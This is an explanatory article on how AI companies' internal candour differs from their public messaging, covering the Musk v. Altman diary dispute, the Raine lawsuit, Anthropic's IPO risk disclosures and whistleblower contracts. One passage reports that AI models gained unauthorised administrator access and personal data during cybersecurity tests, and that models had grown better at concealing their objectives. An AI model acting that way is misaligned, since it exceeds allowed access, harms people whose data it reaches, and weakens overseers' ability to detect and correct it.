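# Internal candour and public messaging at AI companies

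## How AI companies speak inside and outside, and how the difference comes to light

At companies that build advanced AI, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and its rival Anthropic (the maker of Claude), internal candour is frank speech among their own people about risks, mistakes, motives or rivals. Public messaging is what a company tells outsiders in its own name. Most organisations have a gap between what they say internally and publicly on the same matter. The gap draws particular attention in AI because the companies themselves warn that their technology could be dangerous, and outsiders depend on them for much of what they know about the danger.

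### The channels

Most daily communication at OpenAI happens on Slack, a workplace chat program. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked there for about a year from May 2024, recalled getting roughly ten emails in that time, according to Windows Central's *Inside OpenAI's Slack-driven evolution*. Staff write Slack messages quickly, normally without anyone reviewing them first. But OpenAI also restricted some information internally, requiring special permission for some Slack workspaces and closely guarding its revenue and spending figures. French-Owen added that the press regularly reported news before OpenAI had announced it to its own staff.

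At all-hands meetings, executives address the whole company and employees can respond. In February 2018 Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, told the staff that he was leaving to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at any task) elsewhere. Josh Achiam, an employee, objected that Musk's plan to race was unsafe. Eight years later, Achiam testified in court that Musk had called him a jackass and that colleagues had later given him a trophy in the shape of one, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. When he testified, Achiam owned a stake in OpenAI worth more than $50 million, and Musk was suing the company.

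Executives also write memos to staff, which they may not show to a lawyer first. Safety teams write risk reports, which assess the dangers of a company's models. These reports often have a fuller internal version and a public version in which the company has redacted some passages.

Communications staff usually draft an AI company's blog posts and spokespeople's statements, and executives and lawyers approve them. Researchers and safety staff supply most of a system card, the document a company publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards, but the company decides what goes in. Testimony, court filings and securities filings face tougher checks. Witnesses testify under oath and face cross-examination. Lawyers sign court filings and risk sanctions for baseless claims. Executives and their lawyers prepare securities filings, outside auditors examine the annual accounts,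 and investors can sue over material falsehoods. Heavier penalties for error give a company more reason to be accurate, but also more reason to disclose only what it must.

Public messaging is not always milder than internal discussion. On a web page about Musk, OpenAI describes him as "motivated by jealousy" and accuses him of years of harassment.

### Four kinds of gap

A company's internal and public messages can differ in how sharp they are. In a memo to staff on 12 April 2026, OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, accused Anthropic by name of building its story on fear. Angelo (2026) reported in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'* that within the week OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, publicly asked industry leaders in general to tone down their rhetoric.

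Some public statements omit facts. When OpenAI announced a for-profit arm in March 2019, it described investors' returns as "capped". The cap was "north of $250 billion". In a January 2026 ruling, a federal judge saw no evidence that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had given Elon Musk the specifics (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, FindLaw).

Sometimes a company tells the public the same thing it said privately, but later. Altman sent Musk draft terms for OpenAI's for-profit arm on 31 August 2018, more than six months before the public learned of it.

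A company's inside and outside statements contradict each other when they cannot both be true. Musk alleged such a contradiction when he said OpenAI's leaders promised him they would keep it a nonprofit while secretly planning to convert it.

When a company's internal and public statements differ, only a contradiction is clearly a conflict of fact. A harsh memo and a polite press statement can reflect the same beliefs, and a delay ends when the company speaks. Omissions are harder to classify, because an entirely accurate statement can still leave a listener with a false belief. California law accounts for this by including concealment and nondisclosure, as well as false statements, in its definition of fraud.

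### How inside speech gets out

Leaks are the quickest way for the difference to come to light, but an insider chooses one document out of thousands, a reporter chooses the lines, and an editor writes the headline. Much of what outsiders know of Dresser's memo concerns cloud computing. She told staff that demand through a new partnership with Amazon was "frankly staggering" and that OpenAI's older partnership with Microsoft, though "foundational to our success", had limited its reach among business customers. Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026) opened with Amazon and Microsoft but put the attack on Anthropic first in its headline. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Exec Reveals New Strategy in Leaked Memo* summarised the strategy as "Attack Anthropic", although it also noted that Dresser had spent considerable space on the rival. The month before, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic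 CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'*, had also led with the insult, though the story covered the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk as well.

Lawsuits can also reveal internal communications through discovery, the stage of a US case in which each side must hand over relevant documents and messages. Lawyers request material that bears on their claims and quote the parts that help them. Discovery can yield far more text than a leak, but it requires a dispute that reaches court, so it covers only the companies and years involved in such disputes.

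Whistleblowers, insiders who report suspected danger or wrongdoing to a regulator, the press or a protected internal channel, have no reason to report what goes well. Similarly, published resignation letters tend to come from people who quit in protest, since those who leave contented usually have no reason to publish one. French-Owen, an exception, said that no drama lay behind his departure and described a large group of people working on safety. Non-disparagement clauses can skew the record the other way by forbidding current or former employees to criticise the company.

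In an authorised outside review, a company lets a third party, such as the evaluation group METR, examine its models, records or staff under agreed terms. The reviewer may see routine material that leakers would ignore. But the company has a say in the scope and often in what the reviewer may publish, so the risk with a review is that it makes the company look calmer than it is.

Companies also release internal material themselves when it suits them. In March 2024, a week after Musk first sued, OpenAI published his old emails to show that he had backed plans for a for-profit company, as Fortune (2024) reported.

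Except for authorised review, each of these routes is more likely to reveal conflict than routine agreement, so the visible record overstates how much people inside AI companies disagree with one another or with their company's public line. Outsiders can't tell by how much, because they have no count of the ordinary messages. The record can also understate disagreement, because leaks and discovery miss what people say aloud and never write down.

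### Insiders have audiences too

What a company says internally is not necessarily what it "really" thinks, and Dresser's memo is a good example. She was new in the job and was writing to staff at OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic for business customers. She told them that OpenAI was "firing on all cylinders" and that "our positive message will win over time". She said Anthropic stood for the idea that "a small group of elites should control AI", and that it used accounting that inflated its run rate (its current revenue projected over a full year).

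That is how a sales leader motivates a team. The memo is good evidence of what she wanted colleagues to believe about the competition, and perhaps repeat to customers, but weak evidence about Anthropic's accounts, because she had an interest in the matter and her readers had every reason to agree with her. She may also have had outside readers in mind, since the company's news so often reaches the press early that she could hardly expect a memo to a large staff to stay private.

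### Greg Brockman's notes

People usually write diaries for themselves. The one kept by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, became the most contested evidence in *Musk v. Altman*.

Musk, Altman, Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, and Musk gave it about $38 million. By 2017 the founders believed they needed far more money than donors would provide. They discussed a for-profit structure and fell out over Musk's demand for control. On 20 September 2017 Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made a firm commitment to stay. Altman answered the next day: "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman told Musk through Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk, that he would "like to continue with the non-profit structure". In November Brockman and Sutskever met Musk and, by Brockman's account,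 said they wanted to get more results in the nonprofit and to "fundraise there".

Musk sued in 2024, and his lawyers obtained Brockman's diary in discovery. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reported that the entries for six weeks of August and September 2017 filled roughly a hundred typed pages. The argument has centred on a few lines, most of them from 6 November 2017. After a breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman wrote that the "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. He added that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He foresaw "a very nasty fight" in which Musk's "story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him". Later in the entry he wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him". Days later he wrote that "it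 would be nice to be making the billions".

Musk's side read this as a confession. His lawyer Marc Toberoff spoke of "knowingly false assurances" in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. OpenAI replied by publishing longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). In these, the line about a lie comes before Brockman's record of what Musk said to them, and directly after it Brockman drafts something more guarded to tell him, "right now we have these concerns, we want to see the fundraising landscape". OpenAI says Musk was asking the others to "commit" by giving him two more board seats and agreeing not to leave for a time. On its account, Brockman was explaining to himself why he should not agree, and so was avoiding a lie.

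The order of the lines supports OpenAI on this point, and some press accounts got it wrong. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) placed the line after a meeting at which the founders had assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* left out the "if" and reported that Brockman had called the nonprofit commitment "a lie".

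Both sides also left out parts of the entry. Musk's lawyers ended their quotation about dishonesty at "still wanting to do the for profit", omitting Brockman's next words, "just without him", which suggest that Musk had been involved in an earlier version of the plan. OpenAI's extract stops right after that sentence, the most awkward one for its case, and resumes later in the entry.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers wrote in January 2026 that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive". She was deciding only whether the case should go to trial, and at that stage a judge must read the evidence in favour of the party resisting dismissal, here Musk, so she meant that a jury might reasonably see deceit in the notes. Brockman testified that he had never committed to Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. He described the diary as a "stream of thought" in which he puzzled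 things out and sometimes contradicted himself.

The jury did not decide which reading was right, because it never got past the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Musk had dropped his fraud claims just before the trial, leaving breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, Mekelburg and Burnson (2026) reported in *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that on 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury unanimously found, in less than two hours, that he had sued too late, and that the judge agreed and dismissed the case. The cut-off dates fell between August 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim, The American Bazaar reported. OpenAI's lawyers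 had argued before trial that Musk knew enough by 2019, relying on what the company had sent him or announced: the 2018 draft terms, a draft press release and Microsoft's public investment.

Both sides then claimed more than the verdict established. OpenAI's lead lawyer told reporters that the verdict confirmed the suit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk wrote that the only open question was when the theft took place, and announced an appeal, according to The Decoder (2026).

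A private note is good evidence of its writer's state of mind on the day. Brockman's notes show that in November 2017 he wanted a for-profit company and knew that a promise to the contrary might turn out false. To prove fraud in California, a plaintiff must show a misrepresentation, knowledge that it was false, intent to induce reliance, justified reliance and resulting damage. The notes bear only on knowledge and intent. Proving the other elements requires the statement made to outsiders, with its exact words and date. Sam Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law, told Roytburg that without an explicit promise never to create a for-profit subsidiary, it was hard to see how OpenAI had defrauded Musk.

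In the September message, Brockman said that he would like to continue with the nonprofit, but in November he wrote in his diary that he wanted something else. He may have been insincere in September or may have changed his mind afterwards, and the diary entry doesn't show which. One founder's diary also can't establish what the others intended. In the same entry, Brockman recorded Sutskever as saying that his preferences were "not set in stone".

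Brockman's statements to Musk after 6 November matter more. By the judge's account, he kept saying into January 2018 that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit. A person can honestly promise to try while hoping for a different outcome, but Brockman's promise did not disclose that hope. The published record therefore supports a charge of omission better than one of contradiction. OpenAI disputes even the omission, maintaining that Musk and his key staff knew of the preference all along. The best evidence against OpenAI here is Brockman's own prediction that Musk could "correctly" complain of dishonesty.

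## The case for guarded public statements

AI companies have reasons for caution in public that a fair-minded outsider could accept. A few of these reasons can justify saying nothing, but most justify only delaying a statement or leaving out a name or a technical detail.

### Lawsuits

US courts generally exclude hearsay, meaning a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof of what it asserts. The rule has a broad exception for statements by the opposing party. A plaintiff can show a jury a company's blog post as evidence against the company, but the company usually can't offer the same post in its own favour. Frank public statements can therefore hurt a company in court, and it usually can't use its reassuring ones to offset the harm.

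Even condolences need careful wording. In California accident cases, an expression of sympathy to a bereaved family cannot be used as evidence of liability, but an admission of fault can. A lawyer who knows the rule will approve the condolences and cut any sentence about what the company should have done.

OpenAI has faced these pressures in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Malik's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, took his own life on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family sued that August for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, under which a maker is liable for a defective product even if it took care. They alleged that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From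 Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) notes that OpenAI published a post on the day of the suit about safeguards it hoped to improve.

A post like that carries some legal risk. Courts generally don't let plaintiffs use later safety improvements to prove negligence, because that would discourage companies from making them. But California's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this rule does not apply to strict product liability. Malik reported that the family's lawyer has already argued against OpenAI using its changes to the Model Spec, the company's published document on how its models should behave.

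On 25 November 2025 OpenAI answered the suit twice, once on its website and once in court. *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the website statement, offered the family OpenAI's "deepest sympathies", explained that a defendant must respond to the allegations, and warned that the company's response included "difficult facts" about Raine's mental health and life. It did not mention misuse. In court OpenAI's lawyers argued that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", that the chatbot had directed Raine more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). They also pleaded "unforeseeable" and "improper" use, citing OpenAI's terms, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

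PC Gamer called it unbelievable that a company would base any part of such a defence on its terms of service. Carrier Management (2025) reported that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

The harshness has a procedural explanation. A defendant who leaves a defence out of its answer may lose the right to raise it later, so lawyers plead every defence they might need. Misuse is a standard one, since a maker can escape or reduce liability when a user does something with the product that the maker could not have foreseen. The defence fits poorly here, because a company that forbids a use in its terms has evidently foreseen it. An answer drafted this way is poor evidence of what people at OpenAI believe about the death. In its coverage of the case, The Decoder reported that an OpenAI developer had called the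 model involved "insufficiently aligned". Engineers routinely talk like that, but a plaintiff's lawyer would want to quote the remark against the company.

The litigation argument justifies silence about disputed facts, especially about fault, while a case is running. OpenAI asked readers of *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) to "reserve judgment" because first filings often leave out important circumstances. That is reasonable, but cases can run for years, and by then a California court was combining suits over ChatGPT and mental health into one proceeding. The argument also protects only the company's interest, so it is a bad reason not to tell users about a danger they still face. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued, and discussed them publicly while it contested the case.

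### Selling shares

A company that sells shares faces further limits on what it can say. Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, forbids it to make an untrue statement of a material fact (one that a reasonable investor would consider important) or to omit a fact needed to keep its statements from being misleading. The rule can apply to blog posts and interviews as well as financial reports. Investors who sue must show that the company acted knowingly or at least recklessly. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that half-truths violate the part of the rule on misleading statements but pure silence does not. Cautious lawyers can therefore see a reason for a company to say less about a subject, since doing so gives it fewer chances to tell a half-truth.

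The standard is stricter for a registration statement, the document a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it first sells shares to the public. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue over a material error or misleading omission in it without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and banks can defend themselves by showing they investigated carefully, but the company has no such defence.

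The same Act limits promotion around the sale. A company may not offer its shares before filing, and the SEC counts publicity that stirs up demand as an offer. After filing, the company must make written offers through a prospectus that meets legal requirements, or in a few other regulated forms. A company that breaks these rules may have to buy back the shares. In 2004, *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's share sale. Google added the text to its prospectus, which made the company liable for the contents.

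Anthropic's first announcement of its own share sale, in June 2026, was accordingly brief. Anthropic said that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement but had not set a price or number of shares, and that the sale would depend on market conditions. It cited Rule 135, which permits bare notices like this.

The rules on securities offers restrict selling but allow ordinary business communication. Rule 169 lets a company keep releasing factual information that it regularly gives to customers and other non-investors. That plausibly includes system cards, though it excludes profit forecasts. So a company that cites its "quiet period" when it declines to discuss a safety incident is usually overstating what the rules restrict.

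Securities law also forces companies to disclose risks, because a registration statement must describe the material factors that make an investment risky. Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November, according to McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that the SEC has not judged the document's accuracy and that anyone who claims otherwise commits a crime. The main check on the accuracy of the contents is the threat of lawsuits.

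Weeks earlier, an Anthropic researcher had quit, warning that frontier labs were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague had put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%. In Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), journalists wondered how securities lawyers would word such warnings and tried drafting the language themselves. A writer at The State of AI, a website about the industry, expected extinction to appear as regulatory exposure, reputational harm and liability.

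Anthropic's lawyers reworded some of the company's concerns, but its filing still stated the danger. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company told investors AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that the concern existed "within our organization". It warned that its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it. It added that models had become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". It also doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

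Some of the risks had already happened. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that four of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them had used a password it found to take administrator access and reach an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. Lawyers have a particular reason to include events like these, because a warning that something "could" happen can mislead investors if it already has. In 2021 a federal appeals court revived a suit against Google's parent, Alphabet, on that ground.

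Anthropic's ordinary public language is looser and in places more alarming. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, which is far more definite than "could pose". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power" and that nobody can be sure its institutions are mature enough to wield it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI companies closely, complained that the filing mentions existential risk "briefly only in the passive voice" and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Mills called the same document unusually candid. The two judgements are compatible, since Mills was comparing it with other companies' filings and Mowshowitz was comparing it with Anthropic's usual public language.

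The length of the risk factors in Anthropic's IPO filing is weaker evidence of candour than it looks. They run to 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing, but Jay Ritter, a professor who studies share offerings, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list a great many risks. A warning does the company little harm and helps its defence if the risk comes true, so lawyers have good reason to add more. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the document covers what could go wrong for shareholders but has little on the risks to everyone else, and called for a second prospectus addressed to the public. That focus on shareholders reflects the purpose of securities law, which compels a company to disclose harm to other people only where the harm would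 also cost investors money.

Anthropic's IPO filing listed its frankness about safety as a business risk, because its positions could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). This is one of the plainest statements by an AI company that speaking openly can hurt its business. The risk explains why a company might say less publicly, but does little to excuse its silence, since regulators and voters have some of the strongest claims to know what the company thinks.

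### Security, secrets, privacy and early findings

Details of a weakness can help an attacker. If a company announces that a particular prompt gets past a model's safeguards, people will soon try it. Software companies have long handled this problem by telling the maker first and the public later, often after about 90 days, when a repair is ready. The same practice suits most flaws in AI systems and justifies a delay in announcing them. But a test result that shows which steps of making a pathogen a model can help with will still be dangerous next year, so a company can fairly redact those steps permanently. It can still report that the model failed the test. Anthropic's description of the intrusions by its models, as Mills relayed it, gives investors a clear idea of what went wrong without showing anyone how to repeat it.

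Trade secrets raise a similar problem, with less at stake for the public. US law protects a secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it, so a company that publishes a training method loses both that protection and its lead over rivals. AI companies do have legal disputes over confidential information. In 2025, Elon Musk's xAI accused OpenAI of hiring a senior finance executive in a "corrupt bargain" to exploit such information. OpenAI (2025) called this "clearly a false narrative" in its answer to the court.

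Anthropic's leaders have tried to limit what they keep from staff. Amodei said on a podcast in 2023 that his approach was to wall off the few things that really need protecting and be as open as possible with staff about everything else. By July 2026 the planned share sale had made that harder, because employees who know a company's secrets risk insider-trading charges when they sell its shares. According to The Information's reporting, as summarised in *Anthropic被曝9月上市，还要限制员工出售股票* (茄子, 2026), the company was considering making all staff sell on schedules fixed in advance, partly so that they could keep sharing information freely. This suggests that a company can sometimes respond to legal risk by restricting when employees trade instead of what they are told.

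Trade secrets are usually methods, while most of what the public wants to know about a model is how it behaves. A company can describe that behaviour without revealing the method, so protecting trade secrets more often justifies redacting a statement than withholding it.

Privacy can justify permanent redaction, but the person whose privacy is at stake should have a large say in it. OpenAI filed Raine's chat transcripts under seal, citing their sensitivity. In December 2025 it reported that the family had chosen to keep only a select portion sealed, and said it would follow the court's decision. OpenAI also said it had limited the sensitive evidence it cited in public, yet the public part of its answer described Raine's history of suicidal thoughts, which helped its defence. OpenAI may have been unable to make that defence otherwise, but a company that quotes the private facts it needs has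 a weaker claim to withhold the rest on privacy grounds, particularly once the family would rather publish it.

Early findings may be wrong. Suppose a lab investigates 100 suspected faults, of which 5 are real, with a test that catches all 5 and wrongly flags one in ten of the others. The test will flag 14 or 15 faults, and about two-thirds of them will be false. If the lab published every flagged fault immediately, readers would soon learn to ignore its warnings. This is a good reason to repeat a test before announcing the result, but it no longer applies once the test has been repeated. If the possible harm is severe and people could protect themselves now, the lab does better to publish immediately and label the finding as preliminary.

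### Employees' personal posts

Many researchers at AI companies discuss their work on X under their own names. In September 2026 a post by a departing Anthropic researcher passed 100 million views, and a colleague posted an estimate of extinction risk. Although neither was speaking for Anthropic, their posts set off what Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026) described as a "ferocious news cycle" about the dangers of AI.

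Readers have some reason to mistake employees' personal posts for company policy, since they can't see which posts an employer has approved, and employees know things that outsiders don't. The confusion is worst for people who work on policy. Dean Ball, who helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policies, wrote often about AI and openly criticised both the industry and the government. In June 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI to lead a new team, Strategic Futures, and to work on the company's frontier AI policy and internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). In July he explained that he was posting less because readers were treating his personal posts as company policy.

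If a writer in his position thinks aloud about a regulation, a reporter may write that OpenAI supports it. The company then has to disavow his comments or accept a position it never took, and he learns to keep such thoughts to himself. A line in his profile saying that his views are his own won't help much, because OpenAI hired him to shape the company's views.

Ball's reason justifies his own restraint on the subjects he works on. It is a much weaker reason for a company to silence engineers who describe a danger they have seen, because readers are less likely to mistake their posts for policy. The public loses something either way. Ball was useful to readers partly because he criticised AI companies with some knowledge of them, and he now knows more about OpenAI.

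### The economics of staying silent

The reasons so far concern the speaker, but economists have also worked out what an audience should conclude from silence. For the simplest case, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that if disclosure is free and checkable, and everyone knows that the firm has the information, the audience can infer it from the firm's silence.

Suppose each firm's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each firm knows its own quality and can either prove it or say nothing, but it can't lie. If the audience at first values silent firms at the average, 0.5, every firm above 0.5 gains by disclosing. The remaining silent firms average 0.25, so a sceptical audience lowers its valuation and every firm above 0.25 discloses too. This repeats until only the very worst firm has nothing to gain by disclosing. If AI companies met these conditions,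 nobody would need to force them to disclose, and outsiders could safely assume the worst about any that stayed silent.

Two later models explain why firms can stay silent even when the audience reasons perfectly. Robert Verrecchia (1983) added a cost of disclosure, c, such as the value of what rivals learn. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and firms disclose only if their quality is above a threshold, t. A firm at the threshold does equally well either way. It gets t − c if it discloses and the average quality of the silent firms, t/2, if it doesn't, so t = 2c. With c = 0.2, firms below 0.4 stay silent and the audience values them at 0.2. A firm with quality 0.35 would get only 0.15 by disclosing, so it stays silent even though the audience undervalues it. Once c reaches 0.5, no firm discloses.

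Ronald Dye (1985) kept disclosure free but let outsiders be unsure whether the firm has any news. A firm without information can't prove that it has none, so a firm with bad news can hide behind it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the firm is informed. The silent group then contains all the uninformed firms, whose average quality is 0.5, and the informed firms below t, whose average is t/2. The threshold is where t equals the average of the whole group:

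t = (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × t × t/2) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5t)

This simplifies to t² + 2t − 1 = 0, which gives t = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. About 29% of the firms that say nothing are hiding something. Those 29% have an average quality of about 0.21, but the audience values them at 0.41, about twice that.

Both models are relevant to AI companies because lawsuits and rivals make disclosure costly, and outsiders often can't tell whether a lab has run a particular test. In Dye's model, reducing that doubt leads firms to disclose more. If the chance that the firm is informed rises from 50% to 90%, the disclosure threshold falls from 0.41 to 0.24. If a lab announces beforehand which tests it will run, outsiders can interpret its later silence much more easily. AI safety statutes could have a similar effect where they require testing.

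Neither model shows that silence is justified. Verrecchia's c is a cost to the firm, but disclosure that hurts the firm may benefit everyone else, as when a rival learns a better way to detect misbehaviour in an AI model. The models also assume that an audience can check whatever a firm discloses. A lab's claim about its own safety culture is much harder to check than a benchmark score that others can reproduce.

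They also assume a sceptical audience, and experiments suggest that people are not sceptical enough. In Jin, Luca and Martin's *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), one player, the sender, saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to another player, the receiver. The sender earned more when the receiver guessed high, and the receiver earned more for guessing accurately. Senders could not misreport the number. In theory, only a sender with a 1 should have stayed silent. In practice, senders showed high numbers and withheld low ones, and receivers who saw nothing tended to guess too high. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average and closely related to how much they withheld.

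Receivers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback. Readers of an AI company's announcements are in roughly the same position, because they seldom find out what the company left out. The experiment was a game with small stakes, and journalists and rivals may supply some of the scepticism that ordinary readers lack. The result still weakens the argument that companies may stay silent because audiences will draw the right conclusion. If an audience always assumes that a silent firm's quality is 0.3, every firm below 0.3 will stay silent even when disclosure is free, and on average the audience will rate those firms at double their true quality. The VoxEU summary advises policymakers to help customers understand what silence implies.

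### Why none of this covers a false statement

Every reason for caution is a reason to withhold information from some audience. A company can do that by declining to comment, so it rarely needs to say anything false. In court and in the securities markets, a false statement also makes the original problem worse, because it gives plaintiffs a new claim and, if it was deliberate, evidence of intent.

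A serious objection is that refusing to comment can itself reveal the secret. If a company denies nine rumours of a security breach and declines to comment on the tenth, people will infer that the tenth is true. On this view, a flat denial is sometimes the only way to protect users until a repair is ready. But a company can avoid this by declining to comment on every rumour of that kind, true or false, from the start. Intelligence agencies do this when they refuse to confirm or deny that records exist. The company gives up the chance to deny false rumours of breaches, but that is worth doing to keep its other denials believable.

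The disclosure models support the same conclusion. Their results hold only because firms can withhold information but can't lie. If firms could claim any quality they liked without penalty, every firm would claim to be the best, and the audience would have to ignore the claims and value each firm at 0.5. Good firms would then have no way to prove that they were good. An AI company that lies about a safety test therefore damages its own credibility and also gives readers less reason to believe an honest rival's results.

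Half-truths are the harder problem in practice, because each of these reasons can lead to one. A lab that publishes the tests its model passed but withholds the ones it failed, citing trade secrets, misleads its readers without lying. If secrecy is the real reason, it should apply to good and bad results from the same tests alike.

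## The case that the public is owed what insiders know

The argument for disclosure is that if a company is building something that could kill people who never agreed to it, those people have a claim to know how likely that is. The company's own staff are usually the first to find out. Lawsuits, share sales and rivals, however, give the company reasons to say less.

Part of the argument is about consent. A surgeon must tell a patient about serious risks before operating, and a manufacturer must warn buyers about hidden dangers, because each knows about a danger that someone else will bear. Nobody can refuse a risk to the whole of humanity the way a patient can refuse an operation, so the nearest thing to consent is a decision by voters and their representatives, who need to be told about the risk before they can make that decision.

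In the summer of 2026, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, questioned Anthropic about three incidents of misbehaviour by its models. The company told him that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incidents. In a follow-up letter, Casar (2026) called this "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" while the company withheld the logs.

Casar wanted records, but the argument also covers opinions. Few voters could interpret a model's logs, so they would want insiders' opinions too, just as most patients can't read a scan and want the doctor's prognosis as well. Opinions are also easier to release, because an executive's honest estimate of the danger doesn't reveal trade secrets, users' private messages or methods of attack. But outsiders can't check whether the estimate is honest.

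### OpenAI's exit contracts and the "Right to Warn"

In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future AI systems, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The same week, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox why so few people criticised OpenAI publicly when they left. Its exit agreement forbade them ever to disparage the company or to reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI governance, refused, and estimated that the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth.

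Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision and that he was "genuinely embarrassed". Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. His signature doesn't prove he had read the clause. Within days OpenAI released former employees from the non-disparagement terms.

The secrecy did more damage than the ban on criticism, because an outsider who heard nothing from dozens of former employees might reasonably have concluded that they had nothing to complain about. Anthropic had used similar terms in some severance agreements. The EA Forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* charges that the company concealed them and backed off only after the criticism of OpenAI. In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed that some agreements had contained such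 clauses, said that the company had been removing them since June, and told people who had signed one that they were free to say so.

On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, six of them anonymous, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell the public. They wrote that employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account until governments oversee them properly. Ordinary whistleblower law did not help much, because it mostly protects reports of illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signers involved nothing illegal.

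They asked companies to accept four principles:

1. No agreement may forbid criticism over risks, and no company may punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
2. Staff and former staff can raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Companies support open criticism, including in public, as long as it protects trade secrets.
4. Companies do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

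Companies have moved furthest on non-disparagement clauses. In October 2024, Anthropic committed in its safety policy not to use such clauses to stop people raising safety concerns publicly. Anonymous reporting has improved too. OpenAI opened a hotline, and California has required the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel since January 2026. But these channels lead to the company, and the signers also wanted one to independent experts. No major lab appears to have accepted the fourth principle, the most demanding, because it would let an employee decide when the company had lost its right to keep information secret.

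Open criticism is hard to measure, but it has clearly become more common. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, publicly called for tools to slow down automated AI development (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

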